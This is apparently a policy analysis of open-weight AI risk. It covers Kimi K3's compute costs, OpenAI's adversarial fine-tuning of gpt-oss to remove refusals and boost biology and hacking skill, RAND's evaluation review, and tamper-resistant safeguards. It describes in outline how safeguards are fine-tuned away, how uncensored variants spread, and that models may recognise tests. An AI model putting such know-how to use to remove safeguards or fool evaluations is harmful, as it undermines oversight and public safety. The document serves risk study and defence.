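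Running one copy is the least demanding use. A university department, a hospital group or a mid-sized company could rent the hardware, and some could buy it, but most individuals can't. 凤凰网's *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026) calculates that about 25 Mac minis with 64 GB each would be needed just to hold the weights, and they would lack the fast links that data-centre chips use to exchange data.

Fine-tuning Kimi K3 takes a bigger machine than running it, but only for a short time. LMSYS used 64 GB300 chips for 12 hours to improve the model's mathematics through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. The team used a method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The training program still worked in 16-bit numbers, at which the model's 2.8 trillion parameters take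 up 5.6 TB. On 30 problems from a 2024 American mathematics contest, the model's score rose from 13 to 23. The test cut off long answers, so some of the gain may have come from learning to write shorter ones. The run used 768 chip-hours, which would cost less than $8,000 at $10 per chip-hour, five times Hyperstack's H100 rate. A funded research group or a startup could pay that, but it would also need access to 64 connected chips and someone who knows how to use them. Changing all the original weights would take several times as much memory.

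The number of chips needed to serve the public depends on how many people use the model at once. LMSYS replayed real sessions of programming agents on eight GB300 chips. With the usual way of storing conversations, performance collapsed at 16 sessions. After the developers divided each conversation's memory among the chips, the machine handled 48 sessions and produced 541 tokens per second in total, or about 11 per session. At that ratio of sessions to chips, a thousand simultaneous sessions would need about 170 chips. Cloud companies and specialised hosts have that many, though Moonshot ran short in July.

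Almost no one can afford to train a successor to Kimi K3. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions of dollars and says universities have almost no access to computing on that scale. The final training run is only part of that cost. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that Moonshot used 51 million sandboxes, small isolated virtual computers in which the model practised tasks. Governments can afford smaller models. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 688 billion parameters, a quarter of Kimi K3's size, built under the Korean government's "sovereign AI" project.

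### Compute and the concentration of power

In August 2026 Amodei pointed to this need for compute when answering critics who accused Anthropic of wanting to concentrate power. Fortune (2026) reports that he argued AI naturally tends to concentrate economic power because training and serving powerful models takes so much compute. He added that this did not mean only one or a few companies would survive. He said open models solve only part of the problem, since people still need compute to train and run them. He had made a similar point in July, writing that open-weight models without dangerous abilities cost nothing "besides the compute needed to run them".

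In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the US president on telecommunications policy, published a report on open-weight models. It found that they could bring less well-funded groups into AI development and take some market control away from a few large developers. It also found that a shortage of computing power, data or skilled staff can still keep competitors out, even when weights are openly available. The agency advised the government to monitor the risks but not to restrict open weights at that stage.

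*Beyond Release* (Solaiman et al., 2025) develops this point into a framework that separates release from access. Release concerns whether a developer makes the parts of a system available. Access concerns whether people can use them in practice, which depends on resources such as computing, the technical skill required, and whether the system is useful for their purpose. Kimi K3 does very well on release but poorly on the resources and technical skill needed for access. For a shop with one laptop and no programmers, a closed model with a cheap app is more accessible than 1.56 TB of free files. Release still matters in this framework because some kinds of access, such as running a model with no outside connection, are impossible without it.

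Supporters of open weights can fairly reply that users don't need their own machine of this kind, because hosting companies can run the model for them. LMSYS lists Google Cloud, DigitalOcean, Nebius, RunPod and DeepInfra among the companies serving Kimi K3. *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万* (张, 2026) adds Fireworks, Together AI and Baseten, which were all ready on the day of release, and reports that Huawei's Ascend chips also supported the model. Other companies can host a closed model only if its developer agrees.

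Hosting is only a partial remedy. Customers send their data to the host, so they give up some of the privacy that made open weights attractive. The hosts themselves mostly buy chips from Nvidia or AMD. 快刀青衣 notes that Kimi K3's licence also sets extra conditions for companies that offer the model to others above a certain revenue or number of users. These conditions could discourage the largest hosts. Competition among hosts stops the developer from controlling the model's price and customers, but it does not weaken the owners of chips and data centres.

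Compression could in principle let the model run on smaller machines, but Moonshot trained Kimi K3 to work at 4 bits, so the 1.56 TB file size already reflects the easiest saving. Storing every parameter at 2 bits would still take 0.7 TB, and quality usually suffers at that level. 凤凰网 reports that when enthusiasts compressed the earlier DeepSeek V3 to fit on gaming cards, its answers were poor and it broke down after a few hundred words. A contributor to Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page suggested a workstation with 1 TB of ordinary memory and two graphics cards to hold the experts that the model uses most. That setup would require further compression because the files exceed 1 TB, and the contributor had no measurements of its speed.

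Smaller models are more practical to run. When DeepSeek-R1 appeared in 2025, most people who ran DeepSeek at home were using one of the small versions released with it, which had between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. A single Mac mini can run the versions with 7 or 14 billion. Moonshot did not release small versions with Kimi K3. GLM-5.2, the next-strongest open-weight model when Kimi K3 came out, falls in between, with about 753 billion parameters. It needs eight H200s, half as many as Kimi K3. Smaller models spread useful AI widely, but they are less capable, so someone with a laptop is further behind the frontier than someone with a data centre.

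Running a model of a given ability also gets cheaper each year, partly through better software. While preparing for the launch, LMSYS raised Kimi K3's speed on a single request from 44 to about 113 tokens per second by rewriting how the chips carry out the computation, and speculative decoding raised it to about 423. Anyone can use the improved code. But the best open models have been growing at the same time, so the strongest one needs an ever bigger machine. DeepSeek V3 had 671 billion parameters at the end of 2024, and Kimi K3 has more than four times as many.

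Public computing programmes address the shortage directly, and the signatories of the July letter asked for wider access of this kind. For example, *Complex KDA* (2026), a study of the attention method in Kimi K3, acknowledges EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing body, for time on machines in Italy, Germany, Portugal and Spain. Moonshot had published the method, and public supercomputers let outsiders examine it. But an award of research time is much less useful to a clinic that needs a model running every day, and it is not enough to train a rival to Kimi K3.

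Amodei's "partly" seems about right. His argument is weakest on running a model, because competing hosts sell access by the token and a determined organisation can run the model itself. It is much stronger on training, because whoever can afford to train the next model decides its capabilities and whether to publish it, and people who downloaded the last one have no say. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the argument, but the hardware figures come from companies and users with no stake in its case. Some of them, such as Hyperstack, would profit from wider self-hosting.

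### What compute does to attackers

The same costs prevent some people who might misuse Kimi K3, such as a teenager with a gaming computer, from running it themselves. A criminal who uses a hosted copy leaves records with the hosting company, which can screen requests and close the account, much as the developer of a closed model can.

Renting bare machines gets around most of this, because the customer installs the model and the rental company does not normally read the model's output. Hyperstack had Kimi K3 answering requests eleven minutes after starting the software. A weekend's rental of the 32 H100s it used would cost about $3,100. Rental companies can check who their customers are, but a thief using someone else's cloud account avoids the check and does not pay. Fine-tuning away the model's refusals takes more skill, but one group can do it and give the result to others to run. So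 the hacking ability that British and American testers measured in Kimi K3 before its release is available to any organised group with a few thousand dollars or a stolen cloud account.

Compute is also a weaker barrier to misuse than it first appears, because an attack may take only a few days. A hospital that wants a private assistant needs the machine all year, which would cost about $560,000 at Hyperstack's rate. The expense is therefore a greater burden for many of the people open weights are meant to help than for a well-organised criminal group.

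## gpt-oss: how OpenAI tested the worst version an attacker could make

Almost anyone who wanted to misuse gpt-oss could afford the hardware. OpenAI published these two language models on 5 August 2025, its first with open weights since GPT-2. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger one has 117 billion parameters, about a twenty-fourth of Kimi K3's total, and fits on a single chip with 80 GB of memory. The smaller one needs only 16 GB, which many home computers have. On standard tests, the larger model came close to o4-mini, a closed model OpenAI was then selling.

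OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) says the company wanted to release the gpt-oss models to widen access, serve institutions whose data cannot leave their country, and have other countries build on American models instead of Chinese ones.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had announced the plan on 31 March. He postponed the release in June because of what he called an unexpected technical breakthrough, ActuIA reports. In July, a week before the new launch date, he postponed it again for safety tests. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he wrote in a post quoted by Gizmodo (2025).

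### Why OpenAI trained harmful versions itself

Developers of earlier open models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, estimated possible harm from how often the finished model refused unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) argues that this tests only the version the developer released. An attacker with the weights can train the model to stop refusing and then train it further in a dangerous subject.

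Testing only the released gpt-oss-120b would have missed nearly all of its ability on one of OpenAI's biology tests, which asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained it to comply, it scored 62.5%, according to PaperNotes' automated summary of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, which gives the values in the paper's charts. OpenAI estimates that human experts score about 20%.

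OpenAI therefore tried to fine-tune its own model to be as harmful as possible. It imagined an attacker who understands machine learning, has good training software, can collect specialist data and can spend a million dollars or more on computing, but cannot train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. This attacker is far more capable than the novices OpenAI worries about most in biology, but the choice still makes sense because one skilled group could produce a harmful version that novices could download. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that every developer should describe its imagined attacker's skills, money and time before testing, since otherwise nobody can compare the results.

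The training had two stages, both using reinforcement learning. In the first, OpenAI rewarded the model for answering harmful requests until it almost never refused. Its general abilities did not decline. In the second, OpenAI trained one version to be better at biology and another at hacking. It described the method only in outline and did not release either version.

### The biology results

The biology version practised answering specialist questions with a web browser and finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI compared it with its closed model o3, also without refusals, to represent what an attacker might get by tricking a closed model. It also tested three open models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. These are the scores that PaperNotes gives, with OpenAI's figures for human experts:

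| Test (per cent) | gpt-oss-120b as released | Biology version | Best rival open model | o3 without refusals | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers on biological threats | 0.0 | 71.5 | 76.8 (Qwen3) | 72.0 | 20 |
| Little-known practical knowledge | 68.0 | 75.7 | 74.6 (Kimi K2) | 76.9 | 80 |
| ProtocolQA: errors in published procedures | 26.5 | 28.2 | 23.8 (DeepSeek) | 39.2 | 54 |
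| TroubleshootingBench: errors in unpublished procedures | 23.0 | 25.7 | 18.4 (DeepSeek) | 32.2 | 36.4 |

The biology version scores below o3 on all four tests. The paper's text puts it one point ahead on practical knowledge, but the model card and Zhang both put o3 ahead. The biology version clearly beats the open models only on the two tests of laboratory troubleshooting.

Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding the browser. The browser raised the practical knowledge score from 67.0 to 75.4, and the extra biology training added only 0.3. OpenAI had halved several biology-related parts of the original training data, with no clear effect on the scores.

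SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that studies biological risks, helped run four further tests. On average, the biology version did about as well as o3 and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model with a browser. On the virology test, PaperNotes reports that the version OpenAI had trained only to comply scored 42.2%, while the full biology version, which should have been the most dangerous, scored 36.4%. OpenAI may therefore not have found the model's true limit, although the test had only 101 questions, so the drop could be due to chance.

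The conclusion that gpt-oss was not too dangerous in biology depends heavily on tests of laboratory troubleshooting. The evaluation group METR, which reviewed OpenAI's method, noted that o3 already beat the expert mark on three of four biology tests and missed it only on ProtocolQA. On TroubleshootingBench, the gap between the biology version and the expert mark is five or six of the 52 questions. That is a narrow basis for a decision OpenAI could not reverse, although testing troubleshooting made sense because failed experiments are an obstacle for novices.

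### The hacking results

OpenAI trained the hacking version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, competition puzzles in which players exploit a flaw or break a code to find hidden text. The model could use a command line, standard security tools and a web browser, but OpenAI blocked sites that held solutions. The final test included professional-level challenges kept out of training and five cyber ranges (four easy, one medium). In the ranges, the model had to carry out several linked steps of an attack on a simulated network.

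The training made little difference. On the professional challenges, the improvement was within the margin of error, and the hacking version finished three percentage points below o3. No model completed any of the cyber ranges without hints. Removing refusals could not help, because the original model had never refused these tasks. The model did not use the browser in 74% of attempts, and browsing helped in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early on a promising approach.

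An attacker can also keep trying. OpenAI estimated the share of challenges that the model would solve at least once in k attempts with the formula

share solved = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where p is the chance of success on a single attempt and α shows how far retries repeat the same mistakes. If α is 1, the attempts are independent, and if it is lower, each retry adds less. On this estimate, the model would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional challenges. An attacker searching public code for flaws on a private machine could afford that many. Hundreds of failed attempts on a live network would probably alert its owner.

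### What the outside reviewers could check

METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed an early draft of the study and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as urgent. In response, it corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overstated performance and tested all the models again. It also added training on faulty laboratory procedures and created TroubleshootingBench, whose procedures are not available online. It declined to use a more elaborate set-up for every test because it expected little gain.

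METR (2025) explains that the review was narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out in 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether to release the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI approved METR's account of the review before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper.

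METR's most important request was for clear criteria for the "High" level, the capability threshold that decided whether gpt-oss was too dangerous. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them or the reasons for them. The model card gives scores for individual tests, such as 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench, but doesn't explain how OpenAI combines them to decide whether a model reaches "High". Outsiders can therefore judge how well OpenAI measured the model, but they cannot check whether the result was below the threshold.

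### The rule for release

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked whether an attacker could raise the model's capabilities to "High", and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology. In biology, a model is "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get without it. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model stayed below "High". The company also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

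In simplified form, if w is the ability of the worst version, b that of the best existing open model, H the "High" threshold and δ the largest increase that the developer will accept, the rule is

w < H and w − b ≤ δ.

The second condition limits marginal risk, which is a sensible aim for a single release. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, thezvi calls this the right rule, provided that different answers would have stopped the release. Wallace and colleagues say only that the results contributed to the decision.

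**Small steps.** Each release that meets the second condition can raise b for the next one. After n releases that each add δ, the best open model is at b + nδ, even if δ is small. On TroubleshootingBench, the released gpt-oss-120b scored 4.6 points more than the best rival, and OpenAI did not consider that a significant advance overall. Three more gains of that size would put an open model above the expert mark.

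Wallace and colleagues give the same warning and say developers should therefore also consider absolute risk. The first condition stops the climb at H, but only for developers who apply it. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests. The blogger replies that a small improvement from OpenAI changes little if other companies will release such models anyway. That is reasonable for one release, but every company in the chain can make the same argument.

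The second condition also depends on which models the developer compares its own with, and when. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out while OpenAI was testing, and it cited them as evidence that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the field. A developer that waits a few weeks may therefore pass a test it would have failed earlier.

Test scores also don't measure how much a model costs to run. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, so gpt-oss offered similar biological knowledge on much cheaper hardware. Wallace and colleagues accept that ease of use could affect the risk. But they gave the rival models neither the extra training nor the browser, so the table probably understates what an attacker could do with those models, which makes the finding of low marginal risk more convincing.

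OpenAI wanted to release the model, and it also chose the tests, set the secret threshold and decided what counted as a significant advance. Özcan and her co-authors object to the lack of external oversight. Critics of open release nonetheless gave the company some credit. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, praised it for fine-tuning the model, seeking useful outside advice and publishing which advice it rejected. The researcher David Manheim thought the release was about as responsible as possible, but called that "a very low bar".

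The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt was mostly satisfied with the biology tests and thought the release made the world safer on balance, but he still saw a roughly 25% chance that people would later judge gpt-oss to have been "High". That chance is too large for a test meant to rule out that result, and it is a good reason to let outsiders see the threshold.

The weights stay the same after release, but the software around them can improve. The browser raised the practical-knowledge score more than the extra biology training did, and Wallace and colleagues used only simple tools. They acknowledge that other research has got better results by dividing work between several copies of a model. They also had little specialist training data. Their test therefore gives only an approximate limit on harm, and Infosecurity Magazine quotes Wallace describing the aim as a "rough 'upper bound'".

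The paper's results offer some reassurance. Having several copies of the model vote on each biology answer did not help, and no other method OpenAI tried raised the hacking scores by more than four points. Better tools can also work with newer models, so an attacker who has them may have little reason to keep using gpt-oss. This limits the extra danger from old weights, but the original estimate is still not a true maximum.

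OpenAI later relied on the same estimate for gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that it fine-tuned from gpt-oss to classify content. It ran no new worst-case test, saying it had added no biology or cybersecurity data. That is reasonable for a small change, but METR notes that the original study did not cover larger ones. If a biology company heavily retrained gpt-oss for legitimate research and published the result, the new model's capabilities could exceed OpenAI's estimate without anyone intending harm.

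### What happened after the release

Versions of gpt-oss without safeguards appeared within days of its release. PromptLayer's *OpenAi-GPT-oss-20b-abliterated-uncensored-NEO-Imatrix-gguf* describes one that a user created on 7 August, two days after the release, from another user's copy that already no longer refused requests. People have downloaded this version about 52,000 times. Özcan and her co-authors report hundreds of such versions.

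The same thing happens to most popular open models. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 12,360 pages on Hugging Face linked to the removal of safeguards, across all developers. Two-thirds of them offered compressed copies. It also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended a model without safeguards. OpenAI tested gpt-oss without refusals because it expected people to remove the model's safeguards.

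Downloads are a poor measure of harm, because many people remove refusals for harmless reasons. For example, users complained that gpt-oss would not recognise well-known song lyrics. It is unclear whether anyone has used a modified gpt-oss to cause serious harm, partly because investigators can't always tell which model wrote an attacker's code or messages. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) studied how criminals use uncensored models, but its data predates gpt-oss.

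Newer models are far more capable than gpt-oss. Zhang notes that by December 2025 the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored higher on many reasoning tests than GPT-5, which OpenAI had launched two days after gpt-oss. Hacking ability has advanced even more. In August 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete an easy cyber range without hints. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed the closed model Astra at "Critical", the level above "High". With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

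Wallace and colleagues had warned that even small open models might reach "High" if progress continued, and that developers would need new ways to release them safely. Three months after gpt-oss came out, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) still described safeguards for open models as immature. If the six-to-seven-month lag that Epoch AI estimates for open models in hacking continues, an open model could match Astra by about April 2027. Once that model's weights were public, releasing a second model of equal ability would add little marginal risk, and only the absolute threshold would be a reason not to release it.

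## RAND's review of 37 model families: what a fitting test contains

Few developers have followed OpenAI in testing what an attacker could turn their models into. RAND, an American research organisation, reviewed how developers evaluated the open-weight models they released from the start of 2025 to April 2026. The review, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), argues that developers mostly use methods designed for closed models, which miss risks peculiar to open weights. It proposes "proportional evaluation" approaches and compares 37 model families against four criteria, PE1 to PE4. One family met all four, and most (at least 19) met none.

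The successful family was probably gpt-oss. Stephen Casper, one of the RAND paper's four authors, also led a March 2026 survey of unsolved problems in open-weight safety. He and his colleagues wrote that they knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. Their data stops in October 2025, so the successful family could instead be a later one.

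Other developers published much less. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for the most popular model from each of the ten most-downloaded organisations that released language models in 2025. Six of the ten mentioned filtering or choosing training data for safety, with coverage ranging from a sentence or two (Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma 3) to a dedicated section (IBM's Granite 3.3). None mentioned training the model to resist tampering, releasing it in stages or making copies traceable. Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia offered separate programs that screen requests and answers, but anyone who runs the weights can leave those out. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds that Meta released its most advanced open models without publicly assessing them against its own safety framework, which doesn't commit Meta to publishing such assessments.

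RAND's count is good evidence of what the public knows about testing but weaker evidence of what developers do, because a developer may test a model without reporting it. Casper and colleagues warn that "no mention" does not mean "not implemented", and the same caution applies here. Still, people outside the company can't rely on a test they have never heard of, and the release is irreversible whether or not the model was tested.

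Outsiders can do some of the missing testing after release. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download, a set of offensive hacking and sensitive biology tasks, and the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

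### Measuring the model after tampering

Z.ai has since helped to write one of the most detailed accounts of what a developer should check, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It sets out a procedure that Z.ai drew up with Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety and governance. The paper cites RAND's, but it makes its own recommendations rather than restating PE1 to PE4.

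RAND's review mainly calls for developers to tamper with a model before measuring the harm it could do. Ordinary tests, which send the model requests and record its answers, show only the minimum harm, while tampering tests give a better idea of the maximum. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, makes the comparison fairly easy by measuring a model's dangerous abilities before and after someone removes its safeguards. They applied it to Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters and found that the gap between the two measurements widened as the models grew. A developer that relies on refusals is therefore most likely to underestimate the dangerous abilities of the largest models.

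Besides fine-tuning a model, an attacker can delete some of its parameters, merge it with another model, store its weights less precisely or alter its internal signals while it runs. Defences that withstand one of these methods can fail against another. OpenAI tested gpt-oss mainly with fine-tuning and simple tools, so even that testing did not cover the full range of tampering.

Tse and colleagues also ask for three things that answer different worries:

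- **Comparison with existing models and tools.** This measures marginal risk. The developer runs the same dangerous-ability tests on rival models, ideally after giving them the same extra training and tools.
- **Auditors with full access.** An auditor who can only send requests cannot modify the model as an attacker would. Before release, auditors need the weights and a view of the model's internal states.
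- **New tests after important changes.** Results go out of date when the developer changes the training data, the tools or the form of release. The developer should then repeat the tests that the change affects, which OpenAI did not do for gpt-oss-safeguard.

Even a developer that did all this could not test every later modification. Fine-tuning attacks can vary in their data, length, training method and the size of each adjustment, and Casper and colleagues say trying every combination would take too much computing. Models can also improve after release through methods that nobody tried beforehand. Tse and colleagues say frontier models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes a good result harder to trust.

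Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. In the same month, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction. This uncertainty is a reason to leave a margin below the threshold. Testing is still useful, because a developer that finds a dangerous ability can stop the release.

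### Choosing the attacker in advance

How much harm a test uncovers depends on the attacker the developer assumes. Zhang proposes describing that attacker by six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The developer would write this description before testing, much as medical researchers register their analysis before a trial. That would make it harder to choose a weak attacker after seeing the results.

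Catalogues of attackers' methods, such as MITRE ATT&CK, organise techniques seen in past intrusions, which limits their use for a model that nobody has misused yet. Zhang's profile starts from what a group possesses, so a developer can draw it up before any attack.

Tse and colleagues divide attackers into four tiers. Ordinary users rely on published tricks and tools. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build software around it. The best-resourced groups have data and computing power comparable to the developer's. An open release reaches every tier at once, and if one tier modifies the model, all the others can use that version.

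One profile is therefore not enough, because the person who modifies the model and the person who uses it to do harm may be strangers with very different abilities. A sensible biology test would have a skilled team modify the model, then measure whether a novice with the modified model gets further than a novice without it. Trials with human volunteers can measure this more directly than a written exam can.

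Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because using these models takes hardware and expertise. This is true of fine-tuning them, but less so of running a version someone else has prepared, since renting a machine that can run Kimi K3 costs about $3,100 for a weekend.

### Why open weights call for a lower threshold

A closed model and an open one can have exactly the same ability and still pose different risks. Suppose N people try to misuse a model. Each would succeed with probability p, which rises with the model's ability, but the developer's monitoring stops a share m of those who would have succeeded. The expected number of successful attacks is

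N × p × (1 − m).

If monitoring stops 90% of attacks, a tenth get through. Publishing the weights reduces m, the share stopped, to roughly zero, so the same model leads to ten times as many successful attacks. To keep the number constant, p must be a tenth as large, so open release would have to stop at a lower level of ability. The 90% is illustrative. Nobody has a good estimate of the real figure, but it is below 100%, because people get round the safeguards on closed models.

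Tse and colleagues reach the same conclusion by considering together where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society can withstand the harm. Open weights increase the risk from the first two. Society's ability to withstand harm can change over time. If companies that make DNA to order had to screen every request, a given level of biological knowledge in a model would be less dangerous.

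A further reason for a lower threshold concerns measurement. A developer can judge a closed model with its refusals and filters in place, because customers will meet it in that form. For an open model, it is the worst version that has to stay below the limit H, as in OpenAI's rule. If c is the score of the released model and u is what tampering adds, the developer needs

c + u < H, or c < H − u.

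No fixed discount can replace u, because the effect of tampering varies by test. Tampering raised gpt-oss-120b's score by 71.5 points on OpenAI's test of long biology answers, but by only 2.7 points on TroubleshootingBench. A developer that has measured the tampered model already knows c + u and shouldn't subtract u again. The developer still needs to reduce H somewhat, because the loss of monitoring is a separate problem.

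It is unclear how large that reduction should be. Tse and colleagues take their limits from an earlier framework for all frontier models and recommend using overall judgement to decide how much lower to go. That leaves room for local circumstances, but it also lets a developer that wants to release a model find reasons to do so. It would be easier to hold the developer to a number published before testing. *Beyond the Binary* says that without a common standard, one company can consider a model too dangerous to publish while another releases its equivalent after hardly any testing.

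### Releasing a model in stages

A developer need not withhold a model's weights permanently because of a high score. Özcan and colleagues want the degree of openness to depend on demonstrated safety, and Tse and colleagues turn that idea into three zones. In the green zone, the risk is acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning, and the developer publishes the weights. In the red zone, it suspends the release. In the yellow zone between them, the developer might offer the model only as a hosted service, give the weights to approved researchers or widen access step by step.

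Z.ai followed roughly this course with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Citing the risk of misuse, it first let selected security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings. It then opened access more widely through its paid interface, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. If the partners had found something alarming, Z.ai could still have withheld the weights.

Staging is more useful for giving defenders a head start than for observing criminals. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer could use the early period to watch for unexpected uses, perhaps by letting customers fine-tune the model on the developer's servers with few restrictions on the data. This might expose careless attackers, but a patient one who knows that the weights are coming will wait, so a first month without visible misuse is weak evidence of safety.

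Some compromises between open and closed release are more technical, but none is ready for a frontier model. A developer could keep some of a model's layers on its own servers and publish the rest, but users would face delays, and attackers can reconstruct small missing parts. It could make the model run only on approved chips, which would need specialised hardware. Or it could publish an encrypted model that works only on inputs the developer has encrypted. Casper and colleagues say current encryption methods of this kind can handle tens of millions of parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

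### Safeguards that survive retraining

Most of this caution would be unnecessary if developers could build safeguards that attackers could not remove. Casper and colleagues list 16 open problems, covering training data, training methods, testing, staged release and the tracing of copies. The hardest is making a safeguard survive further training by someone who wants to remove it.

Besides refusal training, developers have applied "unlearning" to finished models to try to erase dangerous knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can undo such protections. Tse and colleagues point out that attackers don't need to collect the examples, because they can get the model to write them. Some unlearning methods failed after the model was trained on as few as ten examples unrelated to the forbidden subject, which suggests that the methods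 had hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

Inventors of new defences often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers attack the same defences, the best last only several hundred training steps. This difference is a good reason for someone other than the inventor to test a defence. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

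Keeping dangerous material out of the original training data works better than adding defences after training. UK AISI reports that it can be more than ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning, with little loss of performance. Removing a whole field of science seems to have a lasting effect, but removing a narrow topic or a tendency such as rudeness doesn't. Filtering also discards many harmless documents, and it doesn't stop an attacker from giving the model a textbook. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model trained without material on biological threats could still answer questions about them when the prompt included the relevant text.

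Even a much more durable defence might add little to an attacker's costs. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so overcoming a defence ten times as durable could cost a few hundred dollars. Finding good training data may be the greater obstacle, though nobody knows how much it slows attackers down.

### What a test costs

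Regulators, like developers, have to consider the burden of testing. Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*, ask how the European Union can demand useful information about risk without placing an excessive burden on companies. According to *Science Policy Forum Paper*, a summary by the company Irregular, the burdens they would count include computing, development effort and disruption to a product's release. Irregular's chief executive is one of the paper's co-authors.

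Published prices give a rough estimate of what the computing for such a test would cost. The run that improved Kimi K3's mathematics would cost under $8,000 at $10 per chip-hour. Twenty runs of that size, to try different kinds of tampering, would cost up to $160,000. Two weeks of continuous testing on the 32 rented chips that Hyperstack used would add about $21,500. The total is roughly $180,000 for one of the largest open models, before salaries, specialist data or trials with volunteers. Biology training with a web browser could take much longer than a short mathematics run, so a thorough test might cost several times as much. Matching the attacker OpenAI imagined, who had a million-dollar budget, would require spending on that scale.

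Even a million dollars is a small expense for a company that spends billions developing a frontier model, but time may matter more. OpenAI allowed 14 business days, or nearly three weeks, for acting on advice from METR and the other reviewers. A three-week delay would have lengthened Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag at release by almost a third. A developer without OpenAI's ready-made tests and outside contacts would need longer.

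Small developers rarely train models of that size. A model like gpt-oss-120b fits on one chip, which costs about $670 to rent for two weeks at $2 an hour. Small developers are more likely to lack biologists, security specialists and private test questions than computing power. Free tools such as the *Safety Gap Toolkit* help with the tampering, and a government institute or a non-profit could supply the experts.

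Tse and colleagues would also spare many small developers the full procedure. They reserve the most intensive testing and outside audits for open models that surpass the best closed ones, ask for standard tests of models that match them, and accept simplified checks for models well below them. But this scale shifts as closed models improve. Once they are far enough ahead of Astra, an open model with Astra's hacking ability would qualify for the simplified checks, though it would be no less able to break into a hospital's network. A short test of dangerous abilities, with the full procedure required above a fixed score, would spare most small developers just as well without that loophole.

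## The British and American test of Kimi K3 four days before its weights were published

In July 2026 the British and American governments ran a short test of dangerous abilities on Kimi K3 while the model was still available only as a service. Moonshot had opened paid access on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. The results appeared on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot published the weights four days later, as promised.

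### What the testers could not examine

The two institutes tested a hosted copy. They say they ran a selective set of tests because of the "specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", but don't elaborate. They give detailed results for two tests, one on building attacks from known software flaws and one on breaking into a simulated company network.

The institutes had access only to a hosted copy of K3, so they could not retrain it as OpenAI had retrained gpt-oss. Removing refusals would have made little difference to the hacking tests, because K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of attack. Extra training in hacking might have had a larger effect.

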